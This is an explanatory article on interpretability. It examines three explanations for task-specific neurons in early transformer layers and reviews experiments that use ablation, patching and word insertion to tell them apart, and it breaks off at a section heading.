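# Why task-specific neurons form in early transformer layers: three explanations and their tests

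## Neurons, layers and the three explanations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that passes the text through a stack of layers: twelve in GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and more than a hundred in some of the largest. Each layer contains thousands of small units, its neurons. Some neurons are active on one kind of task, such as summarizing news or judging the tone of a review, and mostly quiet on others. A number of these sit in the early layers, meaning roughly the first quarter of the stack. (Many papers count layers from zero, so "layer 0" is the first.)

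The presence of task-specific neurons in early layers needs explaining. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out the usual picture, in which early neurons respond to shallow patterns, mostly n-grams (short runs of adjacent words or word pieces), higher-level concepts appear in the middle layers, and late neurons mainly raise or lower the odds of particular next words. A task is not a shallow pattern, so either the early neuron has access to more of the text than this picture suggests, or it responds to something shallow that tends to occur with the task.

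### The parts of a transformer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note that "Harvard" is one token when a space comes before it but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". A single idea can also span two tokens, as in "social security", which means something that neither word means alone.

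For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers known as the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token to which every later block adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

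where r(0) is the embedding, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block. Whatever one layer passes to the next, it passes through this sum.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of vectors it computes from those tokens. Later tokens get no weight, so nothing the model computes at a token depends on the text after it. The weights depend partly on content and partly on distance. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates these two influences in the first layer of GPT-2 Small and describes three distance profiles. Local heads give the most weight to the nearest tokens, slowly decaying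 heads spread their weight over a long stretch, and uniform heads weight all the preceding text about equally.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, does the same calculation at each token separately and moves no information between tokens. An MLP neuron can therefore use information from other tokens only if an attention head has already brought it to the token the neuron is processing.

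### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. At each token it has a single activation value:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at that token, after normalization has rescaled it. The neuron's input weights w are a list as long as x, and w·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This sum is large when x points in the direction of w. The bias b is a constant that works as a threshold when it is negative. The function f, usually GELU, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings clearly negative ones close to zero. A neuron "fires" when its activation a is well above zero, and it then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by a, to the residual stream.

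*Emergent Specialization* (2025) gives one formula for the whole block, W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, and defines a neuron as one entry of the inner vector f(W_in x + b_in). Llama 3.1 and many other recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is the product of two values, each computed from x, so it still depends only on x.

The contents of x in the first layer depend on the model. In GPT-2 the attention block runs before the MLP block, so x combines the current token, its position and information that the first layer's attention heads have moved from earlier tokens. In Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, the two blocks work in parallel on the same input. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a first-layer neuron in Pythia therefore depends only on the current token, so it cannot detect a word pair, even if its activity correlates closely with one. In later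 layers x also contains the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a neuron there can respond to what earlier neurons have computed.

For a first-layer neuron in GPT-2, Gibson's analysis allows a closer look at the sum. Apart from constants,

w·x = (1/s) × [c₀ + Σₕ Σᵢ α(h,i) · c(h,i)]

where s is the normalization scale, c₀ is the direct contribution of the current token and its position, α(h,i) is the weight that head h gives to token i, and c(h,i) is what token i would contribute through that head at full weight. The neuron fires when w·x clearly exceeds −b. It can get there because one local head puts nearly all its weight on a single neighbour with a large c, or because broad heads collect small amounts from dozens of tokens. The activation value is one number and looks the same in both cases.

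### Task, context or single word

Researchers define "task-specific neuron" in more than one way. *SelectInfer* (2026) uses activity. It takes the 40% most active neurons on prompts from each task and counts as task-specific those that recur within a task but differ across tasks. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) instead score each neuron by its effect on the model's loss (its prediction error on the task's data). The score is |ΔL|, the size of the change in loss when they set the neuron's output to zero. They estimate it as |∂L/∂a × a|, where a is the neuron's activation and ∂L/∂a is the slope of the loss with respect to it, and keep the highest-scoring neurons, which are the top 10% in their main experiments.

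Each criterion can include neurons that are not task-specific. A neuron can be active without affecting the answer. Leng and Xiong's score ranks neurons within one task, so a neuron that every task needs can rank near the top for all of them. The term "task-specific" fits best when a neuron is much more active on one task than on others and removing it harms performance on that task more than on others.

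A context neuron, by contrast, stays active throughout a passage that has some general property, such as being in German or being code. A neuron for German is active whether the model has to translate the text, summarize it or continue it. A single-word detector is simpler still. It fires on every occurrence of a word such as "article", regardless of context.

These are easy to mix up in practice, because a prompt for a task also has its own vocabulary and set phrases. Summarization prompts contain "article" and "in one sentence", while translation prompts name languages. If only the summarization prompts in a comparison contain "article", a neuron that detects that word will look like a summarization neuron. For example, *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes early-layer activity in ordinary language models as "highly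 task-dependent", yet on a task about working out which named person receives something, many of the neurons in question respond to descriptive adjectives and modifiers. Those neurons seem to respond more to vocabulary than to the task. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) addresses the same doubt by checking whether a "skill neuron" encodes something like telling sentiments apart, or a low-level skill such as recognizing parts of speech, which would help with many tasks.

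How much of this confusion remains depends on the comparison text. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the data contain only people's names, with politicians marked, a neuron for politics in general will distinguish the politicians just as well. If the data contain politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will also distinguish them. A search for a summarization neuron has the same problem when the comparison is random text, since vocabulary, format and length all differ along with the task.

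### Two meanings of "why"

Asking why such a neuron forms combines two questions. The first is what in the input makes the neuron fire in the finished model. Researchers can test this by changing the text or the activations. The second is why training put a neuron with that trigger in that layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce prediction error, so an answer has to explain what the neuron contributed to predictions while it was forming and why the information it needed was available at that depth.

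Gurnee and colleagues make an argument of this historical kind. A property such as being in French affects so many predictions that it may merit its own neuron, free of interference. Word pairs can share neurons with less interference, because only one pair can end at any given token.

What triggers a neuron may not explain why it is there. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks, described "vestigial organs", parts that were useful early in training and remain after a later algorithm has made them redundant. The word-pair and accumulation explanations mainly address what triggers a neuron. Layer depth bears on both questions, since it limits what a neuron can respond to and therefore what training could have built at that layer.

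### The three explanations

Suppose a neuron in an early layer fires on the last word of the prompt "Write a shopping list for this recipe: mix flour, butter, sugar and two eggs, then add a teaspoon of baking powder". Suppose it also fires on the last word of most other prompts about recipes, and rarely fires elsewhere.

According to the word-pair explanation, the neuron is a bigram detector. It fires because the current token is "powder" and an attention head has brought over the information that the previous token is "baking". The neuron seems specific to recipes because this pair rarely appears in other text.

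According to the layer-depth explanation, the neuron's layer determines how much text it can draw on. In an early layer, the vector at "powder" may measurably depend only on the last few tokens (its effective reach), so the neuron responds to a phrase like "a teaspoon of baking powder" and not to the request for a shopping list. A neuron in a deeper layer could draw on the whole instruction.

The accumulation explanation is that the neuron sums weak evidence from many tokens. "Flour", "butter", "sugar", "eggs" and "powder" each contribute a little through heads that spread their attention widely, and none is essential. The version that is most specific about the token pool (the tokens being summed) limits it mainly to nouns.

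Some invented numbers, which ignore normalization, show how differently the word-pair and accumulation mechanisms can make a neuron fire. For the bigram detector, suppose "powder" contributes 2.5 directly and "baking" contributes 2.5 through a local head, with a bias of −4. Together they give 1 and the neuron fires. If one word is missing, the value is −1.5 and it does not. For accumulation, the text has 25 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, and suppose one uniform head gives each a weight of 1/25. If each of the five ingredient nouns is worth 10 at full weight and everything else nothing, the head contributes 5 × 10/25 = 2. With a bias of −1.5, the neuron fires weakly, at 0.5 before f. Replacing "flour" with an unrelated word lowers this to 0.1, and only replacing several ingredients takes it well below zero. Because the head averages, its output depends more on the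 share of food words in the text than on their number, so 25 extra neutral tokens would also stop the neuron from firing, even with every ingredient still in place.

Bigram detection differs from bigram prediction, which *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) studies. Bigram prediction means guessing the next token from the current token alone, for instance "powder" after "baking", whereas detection needs two tokens of input.

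The three explanations are also compatible. Effective reach limits the context available to the other two mechanisms, but it has to be measured and is seldom an absolute limit. Some first-layer heads in GPT-2 already give weight to the whole preceding text, although the first MLP block in Pythia has no context. A neuron in the second or third layer may also combine the outputs of word-pair detectors in the first, with "baking powder", "mix flour" and "two eggs" each counting as weak evidence of a recipe. *Localising recognition*, a web post about GPT-2 Small, proposes another combination within a single first-layer neuron. When the current and previous tokens form a familiar pair, a local head puts almost all its weight on the previous token; otherwise it spreads the weight over about five tokens. The neuron can then respond to many pairs without being a detector for any particular one.

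Researchers tell these possibilities apart by changing the text or the model and observing the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another input. Word insertion adds chosen words to a neutral prompt to see whether the neuron starts to fire. Activation insertion sets a neuron or a vector to a chosen or copied value to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Changing one neuron this way does not affect the others in its MLP block, because the block has a single hidden layer and no neuron in it feeds another, as *We found an neuron in GPT-2* explains.

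## Evidence that task-specific neurons exist and where they lie

To test whether a model has task-specific neurons, researchers disable candidate neurons for a task and compare how much performance drops on that task and on others. They may also disable the same number of randomly chosen neurons, because losing any large set of neurons could make a model worse. These experiments give good evidence that some neurons matter much more for one family of tasks than for others. However, most of those neurons lie in the middle and late layers, and the best-supported examples in early layers serve language tasks such as grammatical agreement.

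### An early test on eight tasks

Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, gave LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model from Meta, eight tasks: answering questions about a document, judging the sentiment of a tweet, naming the emotion in a post, sorting news by topic, classifying legal sentences, and three tasks about how two pieces of text relate. Each prompt contained an instruction, five solved examples, and special tokens to mark the boundaries between its parts.

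When they added noise to the MLP blocks one token at a time, noise at the special tokens harmed the model's answers most. They therefore used these tokens to select neurons, measuring the model's loss in predicting them and calculating how sensitive that loss was to the weights that control each neuron's activation. For each task they kept the 5% of all MLP neurons to which the loss was most sensitive, or 17,613 out of 352,256.

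They then inhibited the selected neurons by multiplying their activations by 0 or 0.05. Average accuracy on the target task fell from 56.8% to 13.8%, while inhibiting random neurons left it at 55.3%. The selected neurons clearly matter to the model, but the evidence that they are specific to the task is much weaker. Inhibiting them also reduced average accuracy on the other seven tasks from 56.8% to 26.8%, compared with 54.2% when random neurons were inhibited.

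For three of the eight tasks, inhibiting the neurons selected for the task lowered accuracy on the other tasks by more percentage points, on average, than on the task itself. In the clearest case, inhibiting the neurons selected for judging cause and effect left the model with about 66% of its original accuracy on that task but only 20% of its original accuracy on sorting news.

Amplification gave weaker results. Multiplying the activations by 1.5 or 2 should help the target task if the neurons carry it out, but average target accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.0%, slightly below the 55.5% for random neurons. Five tasks improved, three of them by only 0.3 points. The largest gain was 5.1 points, on cause and effect. Song and colleagues also picked the best multiplier for each task, which makes small gains harder to trust.

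### Language units in many models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their selection method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models 240 sentences and 240 equally long strings of made-up words, and selected the units that were most reliably more active on the sentences. They examined 18 models in total and tested removing language units in ten, the largest with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

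Their units are single entries of the residual stream as it leaves a layer, not MLP neurons.

In all ten models, removing language units hurt performance more than removing random ones, but how many had to be removed to cause a large drop varied widely. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 language units (0.125% of the total) lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 69.7 to 45.4, while removing 46 random units left it at 69.5. Removing the same percentage of units from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score only from 77.1 to 75.4. Removing 1% lowered it to 55.9, compared with 76.1 when the units were random.

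Removing a model's language units harms more than its performance on language benchmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the model can no longer understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. These units are selective in their activity, since they respond more to sentences than to non-words, but every verbal task depends on them.

The same approach worked less reliably for reasoning. The researchers compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding problems. They compared ten stories about a mistaken belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record to find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for demanding problems and in four of ten for reasoning about beliefs. In Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, removing 1% of units lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from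 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.8% with the selected units removed, but it fell to 39.4% with random units removed, so the drop is not evidence of specialization.

### Forty-six tasks in four families

The strongest evidence for specialization comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, on 46 tasks. Eight were language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine everyday physics, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after winning a competition.

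For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. One pair is "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". They then scored each MLP neuron by a method called attribution patching:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on each of the two prompts. L measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original prompt over the right answer for the alternative, and ∂L/∂z is the slope of L with respect to z. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the model's answer depends on that response. Leng and Xiong's score multiplies the slope by the whole activation, so a neuron that responds equally to both prompts can still rank near the top.

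Han and colleagues considered the neurons with positive scores and kept the top 0.1% for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same family and 3.0% for tasks in different families.

In the ablation test, the researchers took every ordered pair of different tasks, replaced the activations of the neurons selected for the first task with their values from the alternative prompt, and measured the change in accuracy on the second task. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same family and by 2.5 points when they did not.

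| Neurons selected for | Loss on other tasks in the family (points) | Loss on tasks in other families (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Replacing activations in this way misses neurons that respond equally to both versions of a prompt, because swapping one value for the other changes nothing, even if the task depends on those neurons. A small loss on other families might therefore mean only that the neurons do not carry the particular detail that changed. Han and colleagues address this by reporting similar results when they set the activations to zero or to their average.

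Removing language neurons here barely affected reasoning, whereas removing language units in the residual-stream experiments disabled the models. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. The neurons here were found using grammatical pairs such as "the key" and "the keys", which pick out neurons for one grammatical choice. The residual-stream experiments compared sentences with non-words, which picks out whatever a model needs to process sentences. Deleting an entry of the residual stream also discards what all earlier blocks have written to it.

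These results suggest that neurons specialize in families of tasks. A neuron selected for two-number addition often matters for other arithmetic too, and researchers dispute whether any neuron has only one function. The term "task-specific" is accurate here only if "task" means something as broad as formal reasoning.

### Vocabulary and prompt format

Selecting neurons by activity alone, as *SelectInfer* does, is the method most likely to pick neurons that respond to vocabulary or prompt layout rather than to the task. Even neurons that affect accuracy may be responding to vocabulary or layout.

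Song and colleagues found that inhibiting a model's sentiment neurons lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 3.3%. The task has only two answers, "positive" and "negative", so a model that could no longer detect sentiment but still picked a label would be right about half the time. A score of 3.3% means that the model had mostly stopped giving a label. In one example, the inhibited model responds to a tweet with fluent text about celebrities.

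The neurons may therefore have helped the model put its answers in the required form. This is more likely because they were selected through the special tokens, which mark where an answer begins and ends. A role in formatting would also explain some of the damage to the other seven tasks, which used the same prompt structure. To check whether inhibiting the neurons had broken the model, Song and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity was 3.48 before inhibition and between 3.34 and 3.68 after. That rules out a general loss of language ability, but a model can write fluently and still ignore the answer format.

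AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for length, and partly for vocabulary. Sentences and non-word strings differ in both words and grammar, so they also measured how the selected units responded to real words in scrambled order and to grammatical sentences with invented content words. The units responded most to ordinary sentences, as the language areas of the brain do, so real words alone do not fully explain the units' activity. The units also responded more to natural language than to equations, computer code or random characters with the same number of tokens.

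The paired prompts in the 46-task study give the best protection against mistaking detectors of layout or standard wording for task-specific neurons. Both prompts in a pair have the same layout, the same number of tokens and nearly the same words. A neuron that detects "=" or the standard wording of a question has almost the same activation on both, so its score is close to zero. A neuron that detects the changed word can still score highly, such as one that detects "keys" as opposed to "key" in a subject-verb agreement task. Whether such a neuron counts as a grammar neuron or a word detector depends on how it responds to other plural nouns.

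Vocabulary could also produce the grouping into families, because physics problems mention materials and social problems mention feelings. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. If shared vocabulary were enough, the same groups should have appeared in GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 is also a much smaller and older model that presumably represents the vocabulary less well. A separate analysis that accounted for how similar the prompts were in meaning also suggested that shared vocabulary is not enough to produce the groups.

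### How the neurons are spread over the layers

In the 46-task study, the selected neurons for all four families lie mainly in the same middle-to-late layers, not the early ones, though different families use largely different neurons there. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which the text is understood first and later layers then carry out the reasoning.

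Their method may exaggerate that pattern, because they scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. In several of the language tasks, the word that differs between the two prompts is the last token or close to it. The model must continue "Grace noticed that" with "axis" and "Grace noticed those" with "axes", so even a first-layer neuron with no access to earlier words can respond differently to the two prompts. In "132 - 129 =", the changed number comes several tokens before the end, so an early neuron can respond to the difference at "=" only if attention has already brought the number there. If the neuron responds at the number and later layers pass the result along, their method does not detect it.

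The researchers may therefore have found few early neurons for reasoning partly because they scored neurons at only some tokens. Scoring them at every token would show how much this choice contributed.

For the eight tasks that Song and colleagues tested, the task-specific neurons lie mostly in layers 5 to 11 of a 32-layer model. The first quarter of the model is layers 0 to 7, so this range starts in the early layers and extends into the middle ones. Two of the tasks, judging cause and effect and judging whether a clarification fits a question, depend especially on layer 10.

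Where task-specific neurons appear to lie also depends heavily on the rule used to select them. Song and colleagues applied a second method, LAPE, which other researchers had developed to find language-specific neurons, to the same model and tasks. LAPE selects neurons by how often and how strongly they activate, and the neurons it selected lie mostly in the last layers. Inhibiting them lowered average accuracy to 42.3% on the target task and to 35.3% on the others, so they were not specific to the target task, which favours the original rule.

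Their random control is also imperfect because it drew neurons from the whole model, while the selected ones came mostly from a band of seven layers. If all 17,613 selected neurons were in that band, they would make up 23% of its neurons, and inhibiting any 23% of the band might do serious damage. Without a control that draws random neurons from the same layers, the experiment cannot fully separate the importance of the selected neurons from that of their layers. The experiment also does not show at which layer the model recognizes the task.

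AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units cluster at certain depths and that instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) hardly changes their distribution. But each unit is an entry of the residual stream, so its layer is only where the researchers read the signal, and an MLP neuron several layers earlier could have produced it.

### Early-layer neurons in two kinds of model

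*Mechanism Shift* looks at the early layers directly. It compares autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The two pairs are LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-Base-7B. In each pair, the diffusion model started as a copy of the autoregressive one and was then trained further.

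*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* locates the computation for four tasks by scoring the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. It keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring connections and calculates the average layer of the components they join, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In the autoregressive models, this average falls between layers 13.1 and 18.7, out of 28 layers in Qwen and 32 in LLaMA, so the computation is centred in the middle of the network for every task.

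The diffusion models keep a similar centre on the task of identifying who receives something. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver builds an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, the centre moves much earlier, from layer 17.1 to 5.3 in the LLaMA pair and from 16.5 to 4.8 in the Qwen pair.

A second analysis covers the active neurons in layers 0 to 4 of the LLaMA pair. Like the language units above, these "neurons" are single entries of the residual stream. An automated procedure labelled each one from the text that activated it most. In LLaMA-2-7B, the most common label was "descriptive adjectives" on the recipient task (2,821 neurons) and "numerical values or quantities" on Countdown (1,012 neurons). In DiffuLLaMA, it was "synonyms for happiness or joy" on both tasks (193 and 207 neurons, respectively). The claim that early-layer activity is highly task-dependent in autoregressive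 models and much less so in diffusion models is based on this difference.

The labels are weak evidence because some don't seem to fit their tasks. The template for the recipient task is a sentence about two people who go to a store, one of whom gives the other a toy, and it contains no descriptive adjective. Finding 207 neurons for joy in an arithmetic puzzle is equally odd. The paper describes such labels as noisy and uses them only as totals for broad categories. Even if the labels are accurate, they may reflect only vocabulary. A neuron for numbers would be active on Countdown simply because the prompt is full of numbers, and the analysis does not control for this.

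There is also no ablation of these LLaMA neurons to show whether removing them harms one task more than another. The paper's early-layer ablation was done on the diffusion model. Setting selected attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 to zero lowered accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%, whereas removing random dimensions or later components left it at 89.4%. The diffusion model therefore depends heavily on its early layers for this task, even though the labels of its early neurons hardly change between the two tasks.

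## How removing and inserting words or activations tests an explanation

Setting early components of the diffusion model to zero showed that the model needs them to solve Countdown. It could not show what in the puzzle activates them, so finding that out requires a different test.

Suppose researchers suspect that an early neuron marks arithmetic word problems. It fires on prompts such as this one:

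"Mia has 12 apples and some coins in two baskets. She eats 4 apples. How many are left?"

The neuron might detect the pair "how many". It might respond to a short phrase at the end of the prompt because little else is available at its layer. Or it might add up weak evidence from "apples", "coins" and "baskets".

### Changing the text or changing the neuron

In an input test, researchers delete, insert, replace or shuffle words, or cut the text short, and record the neuron's activation. In an output test, they change the activation and record the model's answer. For example, they might set the neuron's activation to zero on Mia's problem and check whether the model still answers 8.

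Only input tests show what the neuron responds to. In an output test, the researchers set the activation themselves, so the result is the same whether "how many" or the three nouns normally activate the neuron. Output tests are still necessary because a neuron can fire on every word problem without affecting the answer.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, 2025) used both kinds of test to check written descriptions of neurons and of features (directions in a model's internal vectors that often match a concept). For the input test, a language model read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. For the output test, the researchers held the neuron at a high value while the model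 continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen neurons. Another language model picked the set of continuations that best fitted the description, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

Descriptions drawn from the texts that activate a neuron did better on the input test than descriptions drawn from the words the neuron makes more likely. Among 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of the first kind passed, compared with 71.2% and 74.0% for two versions of the second. Both versions of the second kind did better on the output test. For example, one feature responds mainly to sentences about business competition but makes words about war more likely, as in "bidding war". Someone who saw only its effect on the output would probably call it a war feature.

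### Ways to replace an activation

Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on text x at a given token, and let D be a collection of texts. The common interventions replace a(x) as follows:

- Zero ablation: a(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: a(x) → the average of a(x′) over all texts x′ in D
- Resampling ablation: a(x) → a(x′), where x′ is a random text from D
- Clamping: a(x) → m, a value that the researchers choose
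- Patching: a(x) → a(x\*), where x\* is a particular other prompt

A component's importance is usually measured by how much the model's loss changes when the component's value is replaced, but that change also depends on the replacement value.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero, mean and resampling ablation with peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They removed randomly chosen neurons from several models and measured how often each model's top guess for the next token was right. The results below are for two text-generating models with half of the neurons removed.

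| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Value from random characters | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| Value from random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Value from generated text | 29.9 | 17.9 |

Resampling did far more damage than any constant value. With 90% of the neurons removed, Mistral's accuracy fell to 9.5–11.7% with a constant and 1.0–7.4% with resampling. The three constants differed little, and for OPT the differences were within the variation between repeated runs. The ranking of methods was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words. With 90% of its neurons removed, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss of all the methods.

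These "neurons" are entries of the vectors inside attention heads. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because their activation function favours positive values, which complicates the analysis. Most of the attention entries vary symmetrically around zero, which helps explain why setting them to zero and setting them to their mean gave similar results. An MLP neuron that fires only on word problems has a mean somewhat above its usual value, so the results of the two methods could differ more.

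Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the replacement value matters so much because replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the text and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If we replace the neuron's value on Mia's problem with its value on a weather report, the rest of the model may process the problem partly as a weather report. It may also receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

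To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when the component is always set to a

They tested this on attention heads and whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the median component, this best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Since the best constant also carries no information about the text, the additional loss from the other three methods comes from spoofing. For most components, then, the standard methods measured mainly the side effects of the replacement.

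Zero ablation was the most disruptive method here but one of the less disruptive ones in the comparison on attention neurons. A likely reason is that the output of a whole head or block is rarely close to zero, whereas the activations of most single attention neurons are centred on zero.

### Needed and enough

Researchers often patch between two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Mia's problem and a version that ends "Who is at home?" The direction of the patch determines what it can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two cases:

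- Noising copies the activation from the altered prompt into the original. If the model stops treating the text as a word problem, the neuron was needed.
- Denoising copies the activation from the original into the altered prompt. If the model starts treating the text as a word problem, the neuron was enough.

Zero, mean and resampling ablation also test whether a neuron is needed. Clamping a neuron to a high value in unrelated text tests whether it is enough, but only roughly, because that value may be larger than any the neuron reaches on real text.

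A neuron can be needed without being enough. If a behaviour requires two neurons to be active, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still off. If either neuron is enough, noising one has no effect, and denoising one restores the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the odds of "Prize". Noising shows that the circuit needs both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising one part at a time restores the answer only when that part is the neuron.

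That neuron is a word-pair detector by construction, but the denoising result does not show this. The patched activation already reflects all of the neuron's inputs from the original prompt, so a neuron that summed evidence from fifty nouns would restore the answer just as well. To find the trigger, researchers would have to change "Nobel" and "Peace" separately and measure the neuron's activation each time.

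The choice of output measure matters too. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss a neuron that makes the right answer a little more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits (the scores the model gives to possible next tokens) of the right answer and a chosen wrong one. For Mia's problem, these answers could be "8" and "16", the result of adding instead of subtracting. This measure can mislead in denoising because the altered prompt may strongly favour the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model will then lower that answer's score and look like a partial success.

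### What each explanation predicts

The activations in this table are invented. Each is the highest value over the last five tokens of the text. In Mia's problem, those tokens are "How many are left?", counting the question mark. The layer-depth column is for a neuron that responds to that phrase and whose activation can depend only on the current token and the four before it. The accumulation column is for a neuron that sums evidence from nouns through a head that weights all tokens equally.

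| Change to the text | Word pair | Layer depth | Accumulation over nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "How many" replaced with "What number" | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| "how many" inserted into a weather report | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "apples", "coins" and "baskets" swapped for "opinions", "moods" and "eras" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Word order shuffled | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Text cut to its last five tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

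The weather report in the third row could end "but nobody knows how many will follow." It contains the pair but only part of the phrase, so the phrase neuron fires weakly.

Swapping the nouns, shuffling the words and cutting the text all distinguish accumulation from the other two explanations, but they don't show whether a neuron responds to a word pair or a longer phrase, because both lie within the last five tokens. Evidence for the layer-depth explanation has to come from comparing layers. If researchers change only the sentence about eating apples, a neuron that depends only on the last five tokens should have the same activation at the end of the prompt, but a neuron in a deeper layer might not.

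These predictions depend partly on the wording. If the question were "How many apples remain?", nouns would make up 20% of the last five tokens (one of five) and about 24% of the full text (five of 21). A neuron that responds to an average could therefore stay almost as active when the text is cut to its last five tokens. A shuffle can also leave "how" and "many" side by side by chance, so the researchers need several shuffles and should check each one.

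Testing whether the evidence comes mainly from nouns requires changing other words as well. If replacing "12", "4" and "eats" lowers the activation as much as replacing the nouns, the evidence also comes from other words. If the neuron responds to countable objects in general, swapping "apples" for "pears" should barely change the activation.

The position at which the neuron fires also helps distinguish the explanations. A pair detector should fire at "many" but not at "How" or "are". A pooled signal should be present before the question begins and persist through it. Adding unrelated text after the question makes the contrast clearer. Over that text, the pair detector stays inactive, the phrase neuron does not fire once the question is out of its reach, and the pooled signal fades gradually as the share of nouns falls.

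A neuron in a later layer might stay active long after "how many" even if that word pair was the original trigger, because an attention head can carry the output of an earlier pair detector forward. A neuron that pools evidence from many words can also be active only briefly if it fires only when the current token is, say, a question mark. To test how the signal reaches a neuron, researchers can silence an attention head and measure the neuron's activation. A pair detector should lose its activation when they silence the head that brings over the previous word, while a neuron that accumulates evidence should depend on heads that spread their attention widely.

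The position test requires the neuron's activation value at every token. The input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept only the highest activation in each sentence, so it could not distinguish a neuron that fires once from one that stays active throughout.

### Texts on which the neuron should be quiet

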